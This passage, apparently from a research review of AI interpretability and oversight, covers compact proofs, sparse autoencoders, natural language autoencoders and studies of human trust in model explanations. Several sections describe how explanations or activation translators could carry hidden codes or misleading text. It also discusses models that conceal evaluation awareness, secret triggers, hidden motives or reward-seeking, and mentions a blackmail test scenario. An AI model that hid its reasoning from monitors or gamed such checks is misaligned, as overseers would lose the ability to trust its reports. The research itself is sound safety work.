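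Some of this instability comes from the language model, whose own predictions also changed with the wording. Ladner and Althoff therefore calculated guaranteed limits on how far an SAE's output can differ from the activations it is meant to reproduce. Special training made these limits much tighter, but only a few of the top 20 features were guaranteed to remain after a rewording.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

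A short, readable explanation can still be false. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an explanation of how a network works by using it to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. If the explanation is good, the proof should be much shorter than one that checks every input, and the guaranteed accuracy should be close to the true accuracy.

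Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and 8,320 parameters, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The networks first give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as they would give a number one lower, so the largest gets most of the attention. They then copy whatever they attend to.

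Gross and colleagues turned this account into 102 kinds of proof. A computer carries out each proof, and they measured its length in arithmetic operations. The table shows some of these proofs, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of two before conversion.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
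| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Also approximate the attention step | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The second proof relies on a mathematical property of these networks. If the network is right on certain simplified inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the corresponding mixed inputs. This proof is four million times shorter than checking every input, and the guarantee drops by less than five percentage points. The third proof groups the numbers well below the largest, since the network gives them little attention, and assumes that the most harmful of them is present. It is another 16 times shorter, but the guarantee drops by 25 points.

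Unexplained dimensions are the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Their number falls as the proofs use more of the explanation, but the guarantee also weakens, because the explanation is only approximately true and the proof needs a worst-case bound on everything it leaves out. For example, a thousand errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 32, but a proof without information about the signs has to allow for 1,000.

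Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the matrix that controls attention. A single pattern accounts for almost all of the matrix and is about 600 times stronger than the next, so replacing the whole matrix with that pattern causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several others. When they approximated each one separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was far larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors fail to build up, and suggest estimating typical behaviour as an alternative to strict proofs.

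The guarantee also depends on the skill of the person who writes the proof. The third and fourth rows describe the same networks and use nearly the same explanation, but a better way of bounding sums doubles the guaranteed accuracy. A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that the explanation is bad.

With this approach, a computer checks the explanation, so the overseer doesn't have to follow two million operations, which nobody could do, and only reads a result such as "correct on at least 70% of inputs". The explanation can even come from a dishonest source, because *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) requires the checking program to return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives. An agent that gave a false account of itself could weaken the guarantee but could not make it overstate the agent's performance,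 so the method does not need the cooperative encoder that rate-distortion theory assumes.

The guarantee requires a formal definition of the right answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "a safe deletion". It also covers only average accuracy, so a monitor guaranteed to be 99% accurate might still miss every dangerous deletion, as the engineer who approves everything does.

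In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to a slightly harder network, which adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that its neurons act like the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. This let them bound the error of the layer of neurons without running it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

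Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Earlier papers had given two conflicting explanations of these networks, and neither produced a useful guarantee of accuracy. The team's own explanation gave a proof three times faster than trying every input, and the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a general test of whether an explanation is accurate and simple.

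Writing each proof by hand takes too much work for large models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes several layers at once. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the resulting bounds were informative for single layers of one type but not for the whole model. One obstacle was that features interact inside the neurons, which violates independent additivity. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, an ordinary crosscoder preserved 10% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovered, while one trained to avoid interactions preserved 63%.

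*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that search vision models for small subnetworks that provably agree with the full model across a region of inputs. The algorithms can also certify that a subnetwork is minimal in a defined sense.

### Whether a short explanation must be wrong

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) covers explanations in general, not those produced by a particular method. It defines the complexity of a function f, K(f), as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. An explanation is another function g that imitates f. The paper's central theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

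The proof is by contradiction. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, and the short program for g would also compute f. K(f) could not then be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

This argument doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong. A monitor might face a million possible requests and reject 1,000 of them, with no pattern to the rejections. An exact description takes about 11,400 bits. "It approves everything" is hundreds of times shorter and is right about 99.9% of requests. That description satisfies the theorem, but the 1,000 rejections it misses may be the reason for having the monitor.

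Rao also derives a minimum error, but the proof covers only the worst-case error. For a yes-or-no output, this result adds nothing to the first theorem. For an output that can be any real number, the minimum is zero, because g can come as close to f as one likes without equalling it. Rao incorrectly claims that the average error must be above zero too, even when some inputs never occur. A network may be complicated only on those inputs, and a simple function could then match it perfectly on all the others.

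One of Rao's theorems concerns average error over all inputs. It covers random functions, in which a coin flip sets the output for each input of n yes-or-no values. A full table of outputs takes 2ⁿ bits. Rao claims that, for nearly every such function, all explanations up to almost that length are wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation could store three-quarters of the table and give the more common answer for the rest, which would make it wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs. The calculation in the proof supports the claim only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table.

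Rate-distortion theory gives almost the same threshold, and the rest of the curve as well. The table is a long series of fair coin flips, so an average error of D requires 1 − H(D) bits per entry:

| Average error | Length, as a share of the full table |
|---|---|
| 25% | 19% |
| 11% | 50% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0 | 100% |

Random functions are hard to explain, but a trained network that does well on new inputs must have learned some regularity, so its rate-distortion curve should be lower. Nobody knows how much lower, because no program can compute K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f, for every f.

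Rao shows that a table of a smooth function's values on a grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, even modest accuracy can require about a trillion entries. Other kinds of explanation may be short. A constant function meets Rao's definition of smoothness and can be explained in one line, so the lower bound Rao states for all smooth functions cannot be right. Rao also concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people understand and negligible error at the same time. The central theorem does not support this conclusion if the error is an average.

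The networks that Gross and colleagues trained show that a short explanation can have a small average error. "It picks the largest number" takes only a few dozen bits to state, and it correctly describes the output of a network with 8,320 parameters for all but about 13,000 of nearly 17 million inputs. But guaranteeing that the explanation held for even 95% of inputs took 34 million operations.

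## Translating a model's internal activations into English

An overseer must learn a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before they can read its output. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in English, which the overseer already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA is a lossy code in the sense of rate-distortion theory, with an encoder, a decoder and a measured distortion, and the English description is its message.

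### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The encoder, or activation verbaliser, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation for one token at one layer inserted in place of a word. It writes four or five short passages. The decoder, or activation reconstructor, predicts the original activation from those passages alone.

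The distortion is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the one that the reconstructor AR builds from the text z:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The verbaliser and reconstructor can be trained without anyone labelling what the activations mean. In each training step, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch, and the reconstructor adjusts its parameters to rebuild the activations more accurately from them. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which a description that leads to a smaller reconstruction error receives a higher reward, making the verbaliser more likely to write similar ones.

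Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing h̄, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

### What keeps the text readable

L doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "safe" and "dangerous" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The error would stay the same, but an engineer reading the text would learn the opposite of the truth. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that any consistent relabelling leaves every reconstruction score unchanged. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader learns anything correct, although the proof doesn't show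 that real NLAs develop such codes.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained without any preparation, some early runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The verbaliser could also copy the model's input text instead of describing the activation, since the reconstructor could recompute the activation from that text. NLAs sometimes quote the input, but they can't copy all of it because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

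The team's main safeguard is to begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at random points and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words. The team then trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude had seen only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what another model might be computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that these summaries introduce unknown biases.

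The second safeguard applies during reinforcement learning. It subtracts a penalty from the verbaliser's reward:

β D_KL(AV ‖ AV_init)

Sanneman and colleagues used this same divergence to measure the complexity of a reward map. Here it measures how far the verbaliser's word probabilities have moved since its initial supervised training, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. With both safeguards, training raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

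The team looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. However, neither safeguard rewards accuracy, and the writing still got worse as training went on.

### What the missing share may contain

When the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variance. The missing part could be noise, or it could include the fact an overseer needs, because FVE weights each part of an activation by how much it varies rather than by its importance to the overseer.

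A rough count of bits shows how selective the text has to be. The prompt for the supervised summaries, reproduced in the paper's appendix, specifies up to 150 to 200 words. At the rates used earlier for English prose, that is about 600 to 1,100 bits, or perhaps more, since these clipped passages are less predictable than ordinary sentences. If the numbers in an activation were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the rule from Cover and Thomas would require one bit per number to reach an FVE of 0.75. Large models have thousands of numbers per activation, so most of the variance must lie in a much smaller set of patterns. An efficient code describes those patterns and omits the rest, so a sign of danger that barely changes the activation would be among the first things omitted.

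*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found evidence of this kind of loss. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested the descriptions at intervals. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had approached a maths problem and when a book excerpt was written. They suggest that details more useful for rebuilding the activation replaced details useful to an auditor. The reward maps drawn by column had the same problem, because their bits went to preserving the wrong variable.

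Squared error can also fail to reward information at all. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with four equally likely activations that point north, south, east and west. A reconstructor with no information might guess east, and the squared distances from the four possibilities are then 0, 2, 2 and 4, which average 2. If the text reveals that the activation points either east or west, the reconstructor gains one of the two bits it needs. But if it guesses east again, the squared distance is 0 or 4, which still averages 2, so the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

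Other information never reaches the verbaliser, which receives the activation from only one layer at one token. The team also scales all activations to the same length, which discards their size. In an experiment on a model with an implanted hidden motive, explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network included terms related to that motive, but those from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. A model may also be unable to put some content into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model trained to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

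### False details and true themes

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the input text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and most of the false claims were at least related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

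The reconstructor can help a little to identify false claims. Deleting a true claim from a description usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although one might expect training to reduce it if true claims help reconstruction more.

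Lek and colleagues got worse results when they repeated the training on three open models. As reconstruction improved, another model could recover more specific information from the descriptions, but the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults also rose. They also checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions. Even so, a model that read only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

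Both halves of that result can be true, because a description can get every name wrong and still make the subject obvious. The percentages also overstate the number of false claims, since a claim about which word the model expects next may be right about the model even if the source text doesn't support it. Lek and colleagues point out that their check measures agreement with the text, not whether a description matches the model's computation.

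False wording can even help the reconstructor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audited 1,517 claims from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, focusing on cases where the reconstruction depended on a false phrase. For example, an invented king from the right dynasty may point to the right region of activation space. Denamganaï cites a more extreme experiment, in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA from deliberately implausible summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, although a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

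One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing did so with a language model as the judge, and the descriptions became considerably more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, however, the text became vague and full of hedges, because a description like "the model is processing text" is never wrong. They therefore used the reward only for a short period at the end. Lek and colleagues instead rewarded a description for how well it helps a second network remove noise added to the activation. This reward can reflect the east-or-west kind of information, and it slowed the growth of unsupported claims while keeping most of the gain in usefulness.

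### Fifty tokens out of several thousand

Accuracy aside, the descriptions are long for what they cover. Suppose the agent on the file server writes a 4,000-token response (about 3,000 words), and the engineer wants to know what the model was computing as it wrote. The table assumes 150 to 200 words per description and a reading speed of 233 words per minute.

| What the engineer reads | Words | Time |
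|---|---|---|
| The response itself | 3,000 | 13 minutes |
| A description of one token | 150–200 | 39–52 seconds |
| Descriptions of 50 tokens | 7,500–10,000 | 32–43 minutes |
| Descriptions of all 4,000 tokens | 600,000–800,000 | 43–57 hours |

An engineer with 30 seconds per request could not finish even one description. Reading the descriptions of about 50 tokens, just over 1% of the response, takes around three times as long as reading the whole response. It may take longer, because the paper elsewhere gives the output as roughly 500 tokens per activation, and at that length the 50 descriptions would take 80 minutes to read. Checking whether a claim recurs adds more time. The team did this by comparing the descriptions of ten neighbouring tokens, which would take six to nine minutes by eye for a single place in the response.

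Computation also limits how many tokens can be described. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so they sampled tokens when they looked for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model recognises a situation as a test. They took 50 random tokens from each response, excluding tool calls, and had a language model grade the 50 descriptions. They counted the whole transcript as aware if any description indicated awareness.

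This method detected models' unspoken awareness of being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the method flagged 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark and 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. On seven of the sixteen evaluations in the paper, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts even though the model had never mentioned being tested.

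The exception was an evaluation in which the model reads that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. Here the model did sometimes write that the situation looked like a test, yet the NLA method flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that only read the responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling, because these remarks took up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long.

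If the suspicion takes up 20 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 tokens has only a 22% chance of including at least one of them. Raising the chance to 95% would require sampling about 560 tokens, and a person would need six to eight hours to read the translations of their activations. Reading the response would take 13 minutes and reveal the same suspicion.

More samples might not have been enough. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement didn't mention awareness, so some of the information was either lost between the activation and the text or never in those activations. The experiment can't separate these possibilities from the effect of sampling. The reported percentages also depend on the number of samples, since a grader that reads more descriptions has more chances to flag a transcript. The team therefore recommends using the percentages to compare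 evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

One alternative to sampling is to average the activations of many tokens and describe the average. With windows of 256 tokens, the 4,000-token response would need only 16 descriptions, or 10 to 14 minutes of reading. Bazzani and Mossing found that the effect of averaging depends on how the information is spread out. In models trained to keep a secret word, the word showed up in the descriptions mainly at the start of a reply, and wider windows made it harder to recover. In another test, the model had invented a fact because a tool it needed was broken. Signs of this ran through the whole invented passage, so wider windows helped until they extended beyond it. An overseer who doesn't know what to look for cannot choose the best width in advance.

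### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even a complete set of descriptions might not explain the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between identifying which state the model is in and explaining what that state does. Reconstructing an activation from its description requires only that the description identify the state.

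One example describes a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", in which the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the list of words alone. If so, deleting the clause about softening bad news does not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing that clause with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only as much as the new words shift the rebuilt activation. The clause about the model's purpose is usually the one that matters to an overseer, but the score does not measure whether it is true.

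The best evidence on the other side comes from editing descriptions and checking how the model's output changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, with matching changes such as cheese for carrots. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The edit succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though some of the lines were odd. Replacing the model's activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

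A second edit did not insert the answer itself, so its effect is harder to dismiss as planting a word. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way. Odd answers were then more common than after a random change of the same kind. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour in this setting, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

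Šekrst and Geld accept that these states influence behaviour. But they argue that the edit may act like an extra instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a record of the prompt or a tendency towards certain answers. They also observe that the evidence came from intervening in the model, and that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a misleading phrase that mapped to the same activation. This seems right, but NLAs are still useful because finding a promising state by other methods takes a lot of work, and the reconstructor makes it easy to turn an edited sentence into an experiment.

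Šekrst and Geld propose making that experiment routine. If editing a clause doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the clause has no support and the output should mark it as unverified. If the activation does change, researchers can apply that change to the model and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts. Šekrst and Geld would also print claims about what a state does separately from the words that identify it, and report how often the NLA's checkable claims are false. But in cases such as strategic deception, where overseers most need an explanation, nobody knows the right answer to check it against.

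Denamganaï measured a related gap between identifying and judging. Language models and reconstructors received a description and had to choose the true account of a conversation from nine. Scores were scaled so that 0% matches a baseline with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect. When the false accounts came from other conversations, these readers scored 58% to 74% on Qwen2.5-7B. When the false accounts were copies of the true one with one or two claims changed, a language model scored only 12%, and about 25% on Gemma-3-12B. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%. A description may thus carry plenty of information about which activation it came from, but very little about whether a specific statement is true.

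Those questions can be answered from the conversation without an NLA, so Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions reveal that a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, which the conversation can't show. A simple linear classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions also did poorly at showing whether a hint had misled a model, and they suspected that the activations contained little about it. Denamganaï's result suggests that, at least in some models, the activations do contain this information, but it is lost when the verbaliser turns them into text.

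### Who read the descriptions

Researchers at Anthropic read NLA descriptions in their case studies, sometimes with good results. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led the team to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

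In the controlled tests, by contrast, language models did almost all the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the claims. Another model graded evaluation awareness, after two researchers had checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it on 97%. In an auditing game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for a model's hidden motive. Anthropic reports that it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools, both times without access to the data that had implanted the motive. Lek and colleagues, Denamganaï, and Bazzani and Mossing also relied on models as readers.

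In one of these results, the benefit depended heavily on the reader. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate with descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than with the text itself. The verbaliser made information usable that Qwen could not extract when asked directly, a kind of gain that Shannon's measure leaves out. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so it had less to gain from any description.

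A human engineer could resemble either model, depending on the question. Engineers also tire, skim and may trust fluent prose too easily, whereas a grading model can read fifty descriptions of every transcript without losing its place. The tests with model readers show that some information survives translation into English, but they don't measure how much of it a person would absorb.

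## Long answers and reasoning traces from language models

Most people who check an AI system's work see only what the model writes about its own answer, not its activations. This text may be a paragraph of explanation, a long record of intermediate reasoning, or a summary of that record. In several recent experiments, it usually raised readers' confidence or trust but had little or no effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

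### How length affects confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimate the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from school physics to professional exams, and GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' own confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

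The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this confidence was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false.

The first measure of quality is the calibration error. It sorts N estimates into bins B by how confident they are, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

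ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |confidence(B) − accuracy(B)|

The second is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
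| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC, model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People who read ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models. We can roughly convert the AUC values to bits if we assume that half the answers are right and that the confidence ratings for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The model's own confidence then carries about 0.15 bits about whether an answer is right, and the reader's confidence carries about 0.02, so most of what the model could have conveyed about its reliability did not reach the reader.

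A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The models wrote the long ones without any instruction about length, and the median was 64 to 115 words depending on the model. For the short ones, the prompt asked for as few words as possible, which gave 24 to 34 words. A third version had no reasoning, just a sentence of about nine words such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." At each length, the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever its real confidence.

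Readers were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, and the data favoured this effect over no effect by 25 to one. Yet the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word sentence, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. At the rates used earlier for English prose, a 115-word explanation contains roughly 480 to 650 bits. The nine-word sentence came in three versions, so it contained at most 1.6 bits beyond the answer itself. The long explanations therefore had hundreds of times the description length, with no detectable gain in decision information.

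In the experiments with alien rules, extra lines slowed readers down but hardly changed their accuracy. Those readers could find the line that applied and check it. The participants in this experiment mostly lacked the knowledge to check an explanation, so they probably relied on cues such as its length. Steyvers and colleagues point to similar results in social psychology and in peer review, where readers find longer reviews more persuasive even when the content is the same.

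### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Readers also responded strongly to the words "sure" and "not sure", which in this experiment did not indicate whether the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if those words reflected the model's real confidence, using only the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to match that confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

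With matched wording, calibration error fell and AUC rose for all three models, as the table shows. By the same rough conversion as before, decision information rose from about 0.02 bits to about 0.08 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. These gains are slightly overstated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the average AUC was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still above the 0.59 for ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people used less formulaic wording and gave similar results.

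This is close to the model by Varshney and colleagues, in which a machine reports the strength of its evidence on a coarse scale. Three levels of wording were enough to recover part of the missing information. The method is only as reliable as the language model's confidence, so readers get no warning when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

Better judgement of the model's answers did not lead to better final answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer to those questions was right 39% of the time. Matched wording did not improve their choices, because a reader who knows that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know which other answer is right. Such a warning is more useful to an overseer who can reject a proposal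 without having to choose another.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models with fairly accurate internal confidence write explanations that don't reflect it. People tend to prefer detailed answers, so training on human preferences may favour long and convincing ones. A model that has already chosen an answer may also produce whatever text best fits it. The second effect was likely in the experiment because the prompt stated the answer and asked the model to explain it.

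### Reasoning traces and arguments for and against

The models in that experiment are several generations old. Newer ones write a reasoning trace, a long stretch of intermediate text, before they answer. A trace can leave out what determined the answer, so it may not be faithful, even though it is part of how the model reached that answer. That role might make it seem a better basis for a verdict than an explanation written afterwards.

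Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared traces with other kinds of text in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 answered physics, chemistry and maths problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The readers were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct verdict on top of a $3 fee.

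The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full trace, a summary of it in under 250 words, an argument of up to 250 words that the answer was right, or two such arguments, one for the answer and one against it. The last column of the table gives the decision information, estimated from the two acceptance rates, where a perfect verdict would carry one bit.

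| Text shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct verdicts | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.003 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.017 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.021 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.032 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.035 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the paired arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports this for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. It produced as many correct verdicts as the paired arguments and about as much decision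 information.

The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was 47.3% for people who saw no explanation, 43.9% with the one-sided argument, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the paired arguments. The clearest advantage of the paired arguments is that people accepted fewer wrong answers, but even this is uncertain, because each group gave about 100 verdicts on wrong answers and a drop from 54% to 47% is about one standard error.

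Whether the paired arguments beat the trace therefore depends on the loss function. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the two perform equally well. If accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, the paired arguments are better. But once a wrong acceptance counts one and a half times as much as a wrong rejection, people in every group would have done better to reject all eight answers unread.

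The effect of each text also depended on what the reader knew. Before seeing the answer, participants rated how familiar the problem was. Those who thought they might solve it with more time gave correct verdicts 64% of the time with paired arguments, 52% with a summary and 47% with the answer alone. Those who said they already knew the answer were right 80% of the time with no explanation, but 62% with the paired arguments and 64% with the trace. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because an argument against a right answer can only mislead a reader who would otherwise have accepted it.

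Readers judged answers less accurately when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A confusing trace more often came with a wrong answer, so readers who took confusion as a warning did well. A tidier trace would remove that warning unless the model also became more accurate.

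### More trust without better performance

*Explaining Too Much?* reports a larger experiment with a similar result for summaries. In it, 559 people received ten reasoning problems in the style of a law school entrance test, with an answer alone, an answer preceded by a full trace, or an answer with a summary beside it. People with summaries performed about as well as people with the answer alone, but they trusted the system more and found it more pleasant to use. This matters because, as Palod and colleagues note, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries instead of raw traces.

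*Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an experiment with 68 people who were checking facts, similarly found that expressions of certainty in a model's reasoning increased trust and confidence. Correct reasoning also increased them, which is desirable. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) added written explanations to charts that showed how a model made its predictions. The 128 participants rated their understanding of the model 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust in it 0.26 points higher. The experiment measured perceptions, so it can't show whether people understood more or only felt that they did.

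A placebo, a text that looks like an explanation but has no useful content, can separate these possibilities. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included one in a series of tests on forecasts of a household's electricity use, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 as the readers. Explanations raised the readers' confidence without improving their accuracy on any of five tasks, and the placebo showed that the increase came from the presence of text, not its content. When the forecasting model received abnormal inputs, explanations made readers less likely to notice that its predictions were unreliable. Because the readers were language models, these results may not apply to people.

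### Why an opposing argument can help

A maths problem and a proposed answer already determine whether the answer is right. An explanation can therefore add only usable information, by giving steps that the reader lacks the time or skill to work out.

A one-sided argument does little of this work. The model writes that the answer is correct every time, so the conclusion has zero entropy. Only the quality of the argument varies, and a reader who can't check the steps sees mainly how persuasive it is. Suppose that persuasiveness has three parts:

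m₁ = s + n + e₁

Here s is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, n is how fluently the model writes about this kind of problem, and e₁ is random variation. An argument against the same answer has the opposite s but much the same fluency:

m₂ = −s + n + e₂

A reader who compares the two cancels out the fluency:

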